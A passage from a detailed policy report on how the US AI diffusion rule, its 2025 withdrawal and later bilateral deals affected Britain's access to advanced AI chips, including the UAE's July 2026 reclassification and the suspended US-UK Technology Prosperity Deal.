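A relative gain can still be valuable, because when demand for chips exceeds supply, limits on some buyers leave more for the rest. The rule also let an American cloud company with universal status put up to half of its computing power in Britain, but no more than 7% in Poland. A company choosing a European site for a very large cluster would therefore have had a strong reason to prefer Britain, though it had the same reason to prefer France, Germany or Norway.

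One could also object to using 2024 as the baseline. If BIS was going to introduce worldwide licensing anyway, Britain's alternative to Tier 1 was a place in the middle group. On that view, the exemption spared Britain that group's restrictions. That was a good reason for the British government to want Tier 1 status, but the exemption still gave Britain no new access.

The list also did not make Britain's access much more secure. Before 2025, BIS would have had to write a new control to restrict British buyers, whereas under the diffusion rule it could have done so by deleting Britain from a supplement.

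### Britain's AI chips against the middle-group cap

The cap Britain would have faced if BIS had put it in the middle group gives one measure of its relative gain. Unvetted buyers in Britain would have shared a three-year cap of 790 million TPP, or about 22,000 B200s. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count toward the cap, so the size of Britain's existing commercial stock does not affect this comparison.

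Public research computing alone would have fitted easily within the cap. Isambard-AI, which came fully into service in July 2025, would have used 11% of it if all its chips had counted. It was too large for the small-order exception, so the University of Bristol would have needed a license. Dawn, the main AI supercomputer at Cambridge, has only about 1,000 Intel chips.

The government's plans were much larger. On 13 January 2025, the day BIS announced the rule, the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which called for public AI computing capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. Taking Isambard-AI as the starting point:

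20 × 86 million ≈ 1.7 billion TPP

That is more than twice the standard cap and slightly more than the doubled cap for countries that gave the US government assurances. But the target date was three years after the cap period ended, and BIS had not set limits for those years.

Private projects would have reached the cap sooner. Companies announced the largest in September 2025, around the signing of the US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data center company Nscale planned Stargate UK, which would run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain. Nscale and Microsoft planned a supercomputer at Loughton, northeast of London. Nvidia gave a total for what it and its partners would install in Britain by the end of 2026.

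The table compares these plans with the cap. It uses the B200's score of 36,000 TPP for all the planned chips, which understates the figure for Loughton, where the companies chose a faster chip. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

| Project | Chips | TPP | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, installed | 5,448 | 86 million | 11% |
| Stargate UK, first phase | up to 8,000 | 288 million | 36% |
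| Microsoft and Nscale, Loughton | about 23,000 | 828 million | 105% |
| Stargate UK, possible expansion | up to 31,000 | 1.1 billion | 141% |
| Nvidia and partners, Britain in total | up to 120,000 | 4.3 billion | 547% |

The planned figures are maximums from company announcements, not counts of working chips, so when the companies would have reached the cap depends on how much of the total they delivered. Less than a fifth of Nvidia's figure would have exhausted it. If deliveries had run evenly from October 2025 to the end of 2026, the companies would have reached the cap around the end of 2025. If only Loughton had kept to its schedule, they would have reached it in early 2027. If every project had slipped beyond 2027, they would never have reached it. However, BIS counted chips when it licensed them, so large orders could have used up the cap months before any chips arrived.

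Construction could have continued after the cap was reached, because chips for validated end users did not count toward it. The route would have depended on who owned the chips. If Microsoft had owned those at Loughton, it could have used universal status, provided that they made up no more than 7% of its computing power. At the B200's score, Microsoft would have needed a worldwide total equivalent to at least about 750,000 H100s, which only the largest cloud companies could approach.

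If Nscale had owned them, it would have needed a national authorization for Britain, which meant passing the security review and accepting the supervision that came with it. The authorization's allowance for the last quarter of 2025 was already nearly twice what Loughton required, and by the end of 2026 a single company's allowance would have almost equaled Nvidia's figure for the whole country. Smaller British cloud companies that wanted more than 1,700 H100s a year but could not afford the review and supervision would have competed for what was left of the cap.

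## January to May 2025: the dispute over the rule and its withdrawal

Critics of the AI diffusion rule objected to its caps on the middle group of countries, where American companies expected to sell chips and build data centers, and to the absence of other allies from the partner list. They rarely objected to what the rule gave the 18 partner countries. The rule's timetable helped the critics. Freshfields pointed out that exporters had four months before they had to comply, which gave the Trump administration an opportunity to intervene.

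### The industry's objections

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" (The National, 2025). Industry knew something of the plan by December 2024, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association joined four other trade bodies in a letter opposing what they had heard (CCIA, 2025). But the Biden administration did not formally consult industry before publishing the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all American chip makers, complained about this in the comment it sent to BIS on 15 April.

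Microsoft and Oracle thought the rule would make them lose business abroad without achieving its aim of hurting China, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025) reported that Oracle was planning a data center expansion in Malaysia that would have far exceeded the rule's limits. Google and OpenAI were also critics, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily (2025).

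Some of the complaints were overstated. Nvidia and the chip makers' association said the rule would restrict consumer products such as gaming hardware, although BIS had widened the exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need their models to spread worldwide because they learn from global usage data, but the rule let foreign customers keep using American models over the internet.

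The Semiconductor Industry Association had better arguments against the country caps. It expected companies to apply early and request more chips than they needed, partly to keep competitors out. To prevent this, BIS had required a purchase order with each application, but a large cloud company with a genuine order for 50,000 H100s could still have taken a country's entire three-year allowance.

Another problem came from the separate rule on chip factories that BIS published a day later. It required factories to presume that unfinished chips from many designers were advanced data center chips. A chip may cross several borders while one company makes it, another packages it and a third tests it. The association feared that BIS would count the same computing power at every step, so that countries with large packaging industries would exceed their caps without gaining any working data centers.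 License Exception ACM should have kept many of these shipments out of the count, but it did not cover repair or refurbishment.

The small-order exception would also have shrunk in practice as chips improved. Some of the association's members had raised the TPP of their products nearly fourfold in two years. For a chip with four times the H100's score, the exception would have covered a quarter as many chips:

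26,900,000 ÷ (4 × 15,800) ≈ 425

### Whether the caps would help China

Industry's main political argument was that customers who couldn't get enough American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. In mid-April, seven Republican senators asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to withdraw the rule. They warned that buyers in the middle group would choose China's "unregulated cheap substitutes", Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*.

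The rule's defenders doubted that China had enough good chips to sell. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) said that Huawei's Ascend 910C had half the computing power per watt of Nvidia's GB200, and that Chinese factories were struggling to produce such chips without defects. A Commerce Department official had told reporters in January that export controls were making it harder for China to develop its own chips, rather than speeding up that development.

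The evidence on Chinese chip supply was mixed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which supported strong chip controls, cited reports that TSMC had made enough components for Huawei to build a million 910Cs despite American sanctions. Chinese companies also wanted these chips, so a large-scale switch to them elsewhere was unlikely in 2025. But the caps ran until the end of 2027, and nobody could be sure what Huawei would be able to export by then.

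### The allies left off the list

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the rule. Two of its members, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, expressed "concern" about limits on some EU countries and said they would raise the matter with both the outgoing and incoming US administrations.

DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the main European technology trade association, argued in its comment of 9 May that splitting the EU between tiers undermined the single market. It asked BIS to treat the EU as one unit and place every member in Tier 1, which would have moved Cyprus there from the embargoed group. The association also named Switzerland, which is outside the EU, among the partners it considered misplaced.

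American companies made the same complaint on behalf of their customers. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, told Reuters that the tiers made no sense because Israel and Yemen were in the same one. The Semiconductor Industry Association wanted BIS to return to its existing country groups and said that more than twenty NATO allies were "inexplicably" in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, but the error doesn't undermine the objection. Using one of those groups, A:5, would have put both Poland and Switzerland in the top tier.

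None of these critics asked BIS to take anything away from Britain, but the changes they wanted would have given more countries the same access and so reduced British companies' relative advantage.

### The case for keeping the rule

Anthropic, the American AI developer, was the rule's most prominent supporter in the industry. It argued that only a worldwide license requirement could stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in one country after another. It urged the administration not to suspend the rule while rewriting it, because Chinese buyers were stockpiling ahead of 15 May.

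One of Anthropic's two main smuggling cases gives this argument little support. The company described an operation that sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between 2020 and 2023. That is about $226 a chip, while Anthropic estimated that an H100 costs more than $23,000, so these were not AI data center chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1. The other case is more relevant. Prosecutors in Singapore, a middle-group country, were investigating a fraud involving $390 million worth of servers, which Anthropic said contained Nvidia chips for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

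The rule's defenders also wanted changes. Anthropic suggested letting countries with good security and export controls move up a tier. It also suggested lowering the limit below which BIS would not review orders, which was 1,700 H100s, or about $40 million of chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted a simpler successor that would require all importing countries, "including allies", to uphold American export controls or face strict import limits. Under that proposal, Britain's access would have depended on how well it policed the chips it imported.

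Two researchers commenting on the rule asked BIS to require more of importers, while industry asked it to require less. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) took a position between them. It recommended keeping the tiers, adding the whole EU, Switzerland, Israel and Iceland to the top one, and telling other countries how they could join. It also proposed cutting the small-order limit to about 300 H100s and dropping the 7% limit on what trusted cloud companies could put in any one middle-group country. Its main argument for tiers was that controls on a few smuggling centers would push smuggling elsewhere, as the 2023 controls on the Gulf and Central Asia had apparently pushed it to Southeast Asia.

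### Little reaction in Britain

The British government seems to have made no public statement about the rule before its withdrawal. Web searches found no mention of it from January to May 2025 in Hansard (the official record of Parliament) or written parliamentary answers, or by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, or techUK, the main trade association for British technology companies. The searches could have missed a passing remark, but they would probably have found a ministerial statement or a debate.

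British ministers were thinking about chips when BIS announced the rule. That day they published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and promoted £14 billion of private investment in British AI infrastructure. TelecomTV's *What's up with… AI export controls, Open RAN, UK's AI aspirations* covered both the British and American announcements.

MPs had their clearest opportunity to raise the chip rule on 14 May, the day after BIS announced the withdrawal, when Kyle and his ministers answered questions in the Commons. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) records exchanges about rural broadband, AI's use of water and a canceled supercomputer in Edinburgh, but no mention of the rule. Kyle promised a "fully funded" strategy for computing capacity, and several MPs asked whether the new US-UK trade deal would weaken online safety law.

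British industry was nearly as quiet. In January, the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade published a comment by its export controls lead, Daniela Turiccki, who worried that countries cut off from American chips might turn to China. She called for international collaboration and did not discuss British buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded 67 comments on the rule. Six senders also published theirs: the two trade associations, Anthropic, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Cato Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organization concerned with catastrophic AI risks. None of the six is British, though a British company may have sent one of the other 61.

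The most likely explanation is that the rule would have required little more than a signed certificate from most British buyers. Companies with Gulf or Singaporean parents had more to lose in Britain, but they had bigger problems elsewhere. The British government was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs on cars and steel, and had little reason to start an argument about a rule that favored it.

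British politicians took more interest in the subject later. In March 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs that the United States could use its foreign direct product rule to restrict access to chips, and could cut off British companies immediately by putting them on the Entity List (Hansard, *Technology Sovereignty*, 2026). Both powers predated the diffusion rule. In July 2026 her committee warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

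### How the new administration reached its decision

In January, Jake Sullivan expected the rule's core to survive, telling Bloomberg he would be surprised if the new administration studied the matter for 120 days and decided that "we really don't need this at all". His forecast looked reasonable for the first few months. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS, told senators in February that he had reservations about the rule and would review it. In March, a Commerce Department official said it was too early to predict the outcome. Officials talked of making the rule "stronger but simpler".

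On 29 April, Freifeld reported that US officials were considering abolishing the tiers and replacing them with a global licensing system, under which governments would negotiate their own agreements with Washington. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, confirmed that some people were pushing to eliminate the tiers, and called it "a work in progress". Lutnick had said in March that he wanted export controls to be part of trade talks. Officials were also considering cutting the small-order exception from 1,700 H100s to 500.

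A global license requirement without a partner list could have been worse for Britain than either the diffusion rule or its repeal. British companies would have needed permission until their government reached an agreement, and American negotiators could have asked for something in return. Neither Ross nor the anonymous officials explained what would happen to the existing partners.

The Gulf states seem to have known more about these plans than anyone else outside Washington. A source familiar with Emirati AI projects told The National (2025) that the report matched the options American officials had been describing to the Emirates. Emirati officials had visited the White House in March, and their government had promised to invest up to $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment were skeptical of relying on such deals. The Biden administration had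 taken months to help broker one, between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and the new plan could require dozens.

On 7 May, Bloomberg reported that the administration would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) added that officials had not decided whether the replacement would be a regulation or an executive order. They were also planning new restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, which they suspected of letting chips through to China. Nvidia's shares rose about 3%.

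The available accounts don't establish which pressure was decisive in the withdrawal. Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributed it to complaints from technology companies and other countries. Officials also faced a deadline, since the rule would have become binding on 15 May if they had done nothing. And Trump was due in the Gulf from 13 to 16 May, where he announced chip deals. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Britain's position played any part.

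### What BIS announced on 13 May

BIS withdrew the rule by press release and changed the wording within days. In the first version, dated 12 May, BIS wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission and would publish a notice in the Federal Register. In the revised version, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), dated 13 May, BIS wrote that the department had "announced" a rescission and that BIS planned to publish "a regulation". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) includes a 16 May note about the update.

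The new wording was more accurate because "initiated" suggested that a legal process had begun, whereas BIS had so far only stated an intention. BIS also toned down a line about Huawei. It had first written that using the company's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but now mentioned only the "risks" of using them.

The two main reasons BIS gave for withdrawing the rule were that its requirements would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies, and that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason fairly described what happened to Poland or Brazil, whose companies had needed no license in 2024. "Dozens" was an understatement, since the middle group contained about 150 countries.

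BIS did not mention the 18 partners, their loss of status, or whether the promised replacement would restore it. Kessler promised an "inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries", but did not define which countries were trusted. Britain could expect to be among them, but so could the Emirates, which had faced caps and security conditions under the diffusion rule, though it was treated more favourably than embargoed countries.

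The release ended Tier 1 in practice by abolishing the tiers below it. British-owned companies kept their access to chips, and companies in most middle-tier countries got theirs back.

### An unenforced rule was still law

Kessler instructed BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. That instruction could take effect at once, but BIS could remove the rule from the Export Administration Regulations only by publishing another regulation. Congress has exempted BIS from the usual requirement to consult the public before changing export rules, so BIS could have acted within days, but it gave no date in the press release.

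The law firm Baker McKenzie advised clients that the regulations "still remain unchanged", but that for compliance purposes the announcement "appears to restore" the earlier position. Exporters could therefore go back to the 2023 controls, including the headquarters test. The firm wrote that the control on model weights had "effectively" gone, although its entry was still on the Commerce Control List.

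The table shows how the written rule differed from BIS's enforcement policy for the kinds of transaction that affected Britain.

| Transaction | Written rule from 15 May 2025 | Position under the non-enforcement policy |
|---|---|---|
| British-owned company buys H100s for Britain | No license, if it meets the conditions of AIA | No license and no certificate |
| Emirati-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Britain | License or validated status for most of the order | No license |
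| British-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for Malaysia | License or validated status for most of the order | No license |
| British-owned company buys 10,000 H100s for the United Arab Emirates | License or validated status for most of the order | License under the 2023 controls |
| Chinese-owned company buys H100s for Britain | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| American developer sends a British company controlled weights | No license, if the storage meets security standards | No license |

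A company relying on the last column depended on a policy that BIS could reverse without publishing a new rule. The instruction also applied only to BIS's own officials, whereas the Justice Department prosecutes criminal violations. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so in principle it could later have pursued an exporter for a shipment made while the text was still in force. That was unlikely, because the exporter could have pointed to BIS's public announcement. A cautious supplier with an Emirati-owned customer in London might still have wanted the text repealed.

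The release also left unclear whether exporters could still use the benefits the rule had created. For example, a company sending 1,000 H100s to the Emirates needed a license under the 2023 controls but not under the new small-order exception, which was still in the regulations. Baker McKenzie thought the new exceptions no longer applied.

### The three guidance documents

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. They explained how BIS would interpret existing license requirements but added no new ones to the regulations. The law firm Steptoe saw the documents as evidence that the administration was changing its strategy on AI export controls without retreating from the controls themselves.

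The first guidance document dealt with Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, sell, use or service an item while knowing that it is connected with an export control violation. BIS wrote that advanced Chinese chips had probably been produced with American technology or equipment in violation of its rules, and that it would presume this of Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The prohibition applies worldwide, so a British data center using these chips could face American penalties even if no American was involved. This left British companies that were worried about relying on Nvidia with one fewer alternative. BIS made an exception for companies that obtained a chip only to test it or take it apart.

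The second document addressed companies that let Chinese customers train models on American chips. BIS warned that an exporter might need a license if it knew that a data center would train models for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that those models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier could not protect itself by avoiding questions.

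The same warning covered Americans who helped with such training, which could include an American engineer working for a British cloud company. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule. A British operator on the list would lose access to new American chips. The diffusion rule had specified which customers British cloud companies could not rent to, and above what scale of training, whereas the new guidance left the companies to judge a customer's purposes.

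The third document listed eleven warning signs of smuggling and the checks that exporters should make on new customers and data centers. The signs included a buyer with no known installation address, or one that shared its premises with a sanctioned company. BIS recommended these checks especially for destinations outside country group A:1. Britain is in that group, so it still received slightly more favorable treatment than most of the world, but so did Switzerland, which the diffusion rule had put in the middle tier.

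## May 2025 to October 2026: an unenforced rule and access by bilateral deal

The AI diffusion rule stayed in the Export Administration Regulations for 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce it. During that time BIS applied the older 2023 controls, under which British-owned companies needed no license to bring chips to Britain. The Trump administration meanwhile negotiated chip exports with individual governments, starting in the Gulf. Britain also signed a technology agreement with the United States, but the agreement did not guarantee any chips.

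### The rule stays in the regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security promised in a May 2025 press release to issue a regulation formalizing the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. Neither had appeared by summer 2026. The eCFR still included License Exception AIA on 7 August 2026, so an exporter who read only the regulations would have concluded that shipping H100s to London required a signed certificate.

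BIS could have removed the text quickly. In July 2026 it published a rule on the United Arab Emirates that took effect the day BIS filed it, without public consultation. That rule amended the section containing the worldwide license requirement, but BIS left the requirement in place. Most likely, officials wanted to publish the repeal together with a replacement and could not agree on one.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, for a ruling on the announcement under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove it.

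The Commerce Department argued that its press release only began the repeal process and explained how officials would use their discretion in the meantime. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, accepted this argument for the planned repeal, which was not yet final. But GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was final and applied to every company the rule covered.

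Agencies can make some procedural changes without telling Congress, so GAO also had to decide whether this one changed anyone's rights or obligations. It compared the case with an Education Department policy that, for a year, did not penalize student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing, whereas exporters no longer had to comply with the diffusion rule at all. The Commerce Department also weakened its case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

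GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which could not take effect until the department submitted it to Congress. It wrote that the diffusion rule "remains legally in effect". GAO's conclusion had little practical force, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) thought the conclusion mainly added to the confusion.

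The law firm Pillsbury noted that BIS had not submitted the policy to Congress or said whether it would. BIS had a reason not to submit it, since Congress could then have voted it down, which would also have barred BIS from adopting substantially the same policy again.

### What exporters risked

Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule, because the government has five years to seek penalties. For a shipment in October 2026, that period runs until October 2031, well into the next president's term.

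The risk depended on who owned the British buyer. If the buyer was British-owned, the supplier could remove most of the risk by doing some paperwork to collect the AIA certificate anyway. An Emirati-owned buyer in London did not qualify for AIA, so a supplier who wanted to comply with the rule as printed would have had to apply for a license that BIS no longer required.

Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which bans dealing with goods known to be connected with a violation. On a strict reading, a shipment that broke the printed rule could have caused problems for anyone who later resold or serviced the chips. There is no sign that BIS ever applied this reading to shipments to Britain.

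The way BIS drafted the diffusion rule caused another problem. The 2023 headquarters test, which required a license for companies with parents in China, other embargoed countries or Macau, originally had its own paragraph in the regulations. For the top category of chips, the diffusion rule deleted that paragraph and made the test part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirement, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test still applied.

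BIS answered on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the test predated the diffusion rule and that the non-enforcement policy had never covered the test. A supplier shipping H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in London had therefore needed a license throughout.

Some suppliers may have got this wrong in good faith. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* warned of "inadvertent violations" and noted that BIS had directed readers to its procedure for disclosing past breaches. BIS allowed "bona fide" data center operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", but did not define "bona fide". A Chinese-owned data center in Britain could therefore keep running its installed chips, but new ones required a license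 that BIS would probably refuse.

The clearest account of what BIS was enforcing came in July 2026, in the background section of its rule on the Emirates. For the top category of chips, BIS was essentially applying the 2023 rule, with its list of D-group countries and its headquarters test. Exporters still lacked answers on smaller points. When BIS repealed the diffusion rule that November, Morrison Foerster complained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) of a "lack of clarity" about the parts that had put older BIS guidance into regulation.

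### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

Lawyers had expected new controls to follow the tiers. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities including a stricter worldwide license without tiers, new controls aimed at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia, and direct negotiations between governments, which the administration pursued first.

Trump announced chip deals while visiting the Gulf in the week BIS withdrew the rule. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States, and Washington agreed to let them have advanced chips. The Saudi government also had to give assurances before the country could buy them, according to a Commerce Department document that Alper and Nellis of Reuters described in March 2026. The Emirati deal was an "Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework", which BIS later cited as a basis for easing its controls,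 without mentioning any number of chips.

The agreements did not change the regulations at first. Both countries were in group D:4, so companies there still needed licenses under the 2023 controls. The agreements made BIS more likely to grant them.

Under the diffusion rule, a middle-group country knew its chip cap in advance, and its government could double the cap by giving the required assurances. Access under the new approach depended instead on what a country could offer, and the Gulf states could offer a great deal of money. BIS wrote in 2026 that Emirati direct investment in the United States was worth more than $1 trillion.

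### The Emirates join country group A:5

The Emirates' access became part of the regulations on 10 July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), which BIS published in the Federal Register, removed the country from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and added it to A:5, the group of close partners that includes Britain.

BIS gave several reasons: a defense partnership dating from 2024, Emirati support during a recent American military operation, the AI framework, and the country's own export controls, which BIS monitors through an officer posted there. The choice was still unusual because, as Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) points out, the Emirates belong to none of the four main international export control bodies.

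Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips. BIS kept it for the Emirates and exempted only buyers on a new list of approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42, the Emirati AI company, and Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

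The approvals for G42 and Core42 last 270 days from when the rule took effect. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the two would have to apply again if they had not become "U.S. companies" by then. It did not define the term, as Squire Patton Boggs notes, so it is unclear whether moving a headquarters would be enough or whether the owners would have to change too. The note in the regulations is stricter than the preamble, since it makes both approvals expire automatically unless BIS announces otherwise, whatever the companies have done. The approvals for the eight American companies have no expiry date.

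Other companies operating in the Emirates can ask BIS for approval. The commerce secretary consults the secretary of state and the national security adviser, considers the applicant's compliance record, and decides within 30 days. Approval does not override the bans on particular uses and users, such as weapons programs and companies on the Entity List.

Some coverage made the change sound broader than it was. Varghese's Gulf News article, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, listed the Emirati investment company MGX as a beneficiary alongside G42 and Core42. MGX is not on the approved list, and BIS said only that it intended to look favorably on license applications involving the company.

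### Emirati access compared with Tier 2

The diffusion rule would have put the Emirates in the middle group. The table compares the two systems for a data center there and gives the diffusion rule's limits in H100s.

| Buyer | Middle group under the AI diffusion rule | Rule of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 1,700 chips a year without a license. More under the country cap of 50,000, or up to 270,000 by the end of 2026 as a national validated end user | No license and no limit on numbers, until 6 April 2027 |
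| Microsoft | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing power as a universal validated end user | No license and no limit on numbers |
| Emirati company not on the list | 1,700 chips a year without a license. More under the country cap or as a national validated end user | License for any number |
| British-owned company | 1,700 chips a year without a license. More by license, or up to 7% of its worldwide computing power as a universal validated end user | License for any number, unless BIS approves it by name |

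The July 2026 rule's published terms were better for the approved companies than the diffusion rule's. Microsoft no longer had to keep 93% of its computing power elsewhere, and G42 no longer faced a ceiling. The new rule also contained nothing like the diffusion rule's published standards for guards, staff screening and annual inspections, although BIS could have set conditions in private.

Smaller buyers did worse. Under the diffusion rule, an Emirati hospital group could have bought a few hundred H100s by certifying that it was within its limit. In July 2026, unless it was a government agency, it needed a license to buy even a single H100.

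G42's position was also less secure than it would have been as a national validated end user. The diffusion rule set allowances for each quarter through 2027, so an approved company could have planned construction around them. G42 had 270 days, less than a large data center usually takes to build. Squire Patton Boggs stresses that the whole arrangement is administrative, so BIS can revise it as quickly as it made it.

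Britain's place in A:5 still gave it much easier access to chips than the Emirates had. Any British-owned company could buy chips for use in Britain without being on an approved list. Even Emirati companies could get chips more easily in Britain than at home, because BIS was not applying the diffusion rule's headquarters test to them. An Emirati company that was not on the approved list could order 10,000 H100s for a site in England without a license, but needed a license to install a single H100 in Dubai.

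British companies that wanted to build in the Emirates had more reason to regret the loss of Tier 1. The diffusion rule would have let them apply for universal validated status on much the same terms as American companies. The July 2026 list included eight American companies and no British ones, so a British cloud company bidding for work in Abu Dhabi had to get a license or be approved by name, while Microsoft and Oracle could ship chips immediately. British companies had needed a license since 2023, but until July 2026 their American competitors had generally needed one too.

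### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Britain signed its own agreement with the United States, the Technology Prosperity Deal, on 18 September 2025, four months after the Gulf deals. The signing took place at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. The deal covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology.

The deal is a memorandum of understanding, which governments use to record intentions without making a treaty. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* states that the deal creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either government can leave by giving written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) adds that the deal does not commit either government to specific changes in its laws, policies or trade rules.

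BritishAmerican Business' *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, an analysis by a transatlantic business group, counts 27 commitments in the text, none of which guarantees a supply of chips. The text published by the White House mentions chips once, in a line about promoting American and British exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". Promoting exports does not oblige BIS to allow any particular shipment. The memorandum does not mention export controls on chips, and the only licensing it discusses is for nuclear reactors.

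The text has more on computing power for research, which the governments intend to help researchers access. They also intend to allocate computing time for joint projects through two existing public programs, the US National AI Research Resource and its British counterpart. This could let a British scientist run a model on an American public supercomputer, or the reverse. The governments also intend to collaborate on secure AI infrastructure and AI hardware, and to bring their AI testing institutes closer together.

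In the memorandum's opening paragraphs, the two governments call each other "most trusted security and defense partners". This is the closest the deal comes to Tier 1 status, but it did not change how BIS treated exports to Britain. License Exception AIA had given exporters a conditional permission that they could rely on in law unless BIS withdrew it, but the memorandum gave them no such permission.

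Most of the attention went to companies' investment announcements. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave were among those that promised a combined £31 billion alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure in Britain, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. These plans depended on large shipments of American chips to Britain, which the controls BIS was enforcing allowed, but the memorandum did not guarantee that such shipments would remain allowed.

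### Suspension in December 2025

The United States suspended the deal within three months. AJ Bell's *US suspends implementation of UK tech cooperation deal* dates the suspension to 16 December 2025, but officials had confirmed it a day earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

The dispute was about trade. The British government said Washington had pressed for concessions outside the technology partnership. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported American concerns about British digital regulation and food standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before cooperation could resume.

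The memorandum made this easy because it "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the tariff agreement that the two countries had reached in May 2025. The American government could therefore say that the condition was not met, without giving notice to leave or waiting 180 days. That wording also leaves open whether the memorandum had ever become operative.

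The suspension did not change the Export Administration Regulations, so British-owned companies could keep buying H100s and B200s without a license. Research cooperation was more exposed, but it also continued. In September 2026 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026) announced a supercomputing partnership between the UK Atomic Energy Authority and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in a field the memorandum covers, so the agencies evidently did not need the larger deal to work together.

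British ministers continued to treat the deal as a success. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a similar deal with the European Union and said the American one had led to £300 billion of commercial activity (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). That is almost ten times the £31 billion that technology companies had announced, so his figure must include a lot of other business.

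Talks on the deal had restarted in February 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kirkwood, but by the end of October they had only partly revived it. The main obstacles were Britain's online safety rules and its digital services tax, a 2% levy on the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington was threatening 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. Ventura (2026) reports an American warning that this was "not a bluff" in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*.

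Andy Burnham's government, which had replaced Keir Starmer's, said in August that it was willing to discuss the tax. It seemed to mean replacing the tax with an international arrangement once one existed, which might take years. By October, companies had abandoned some of the investments they had announced alongside the deal.

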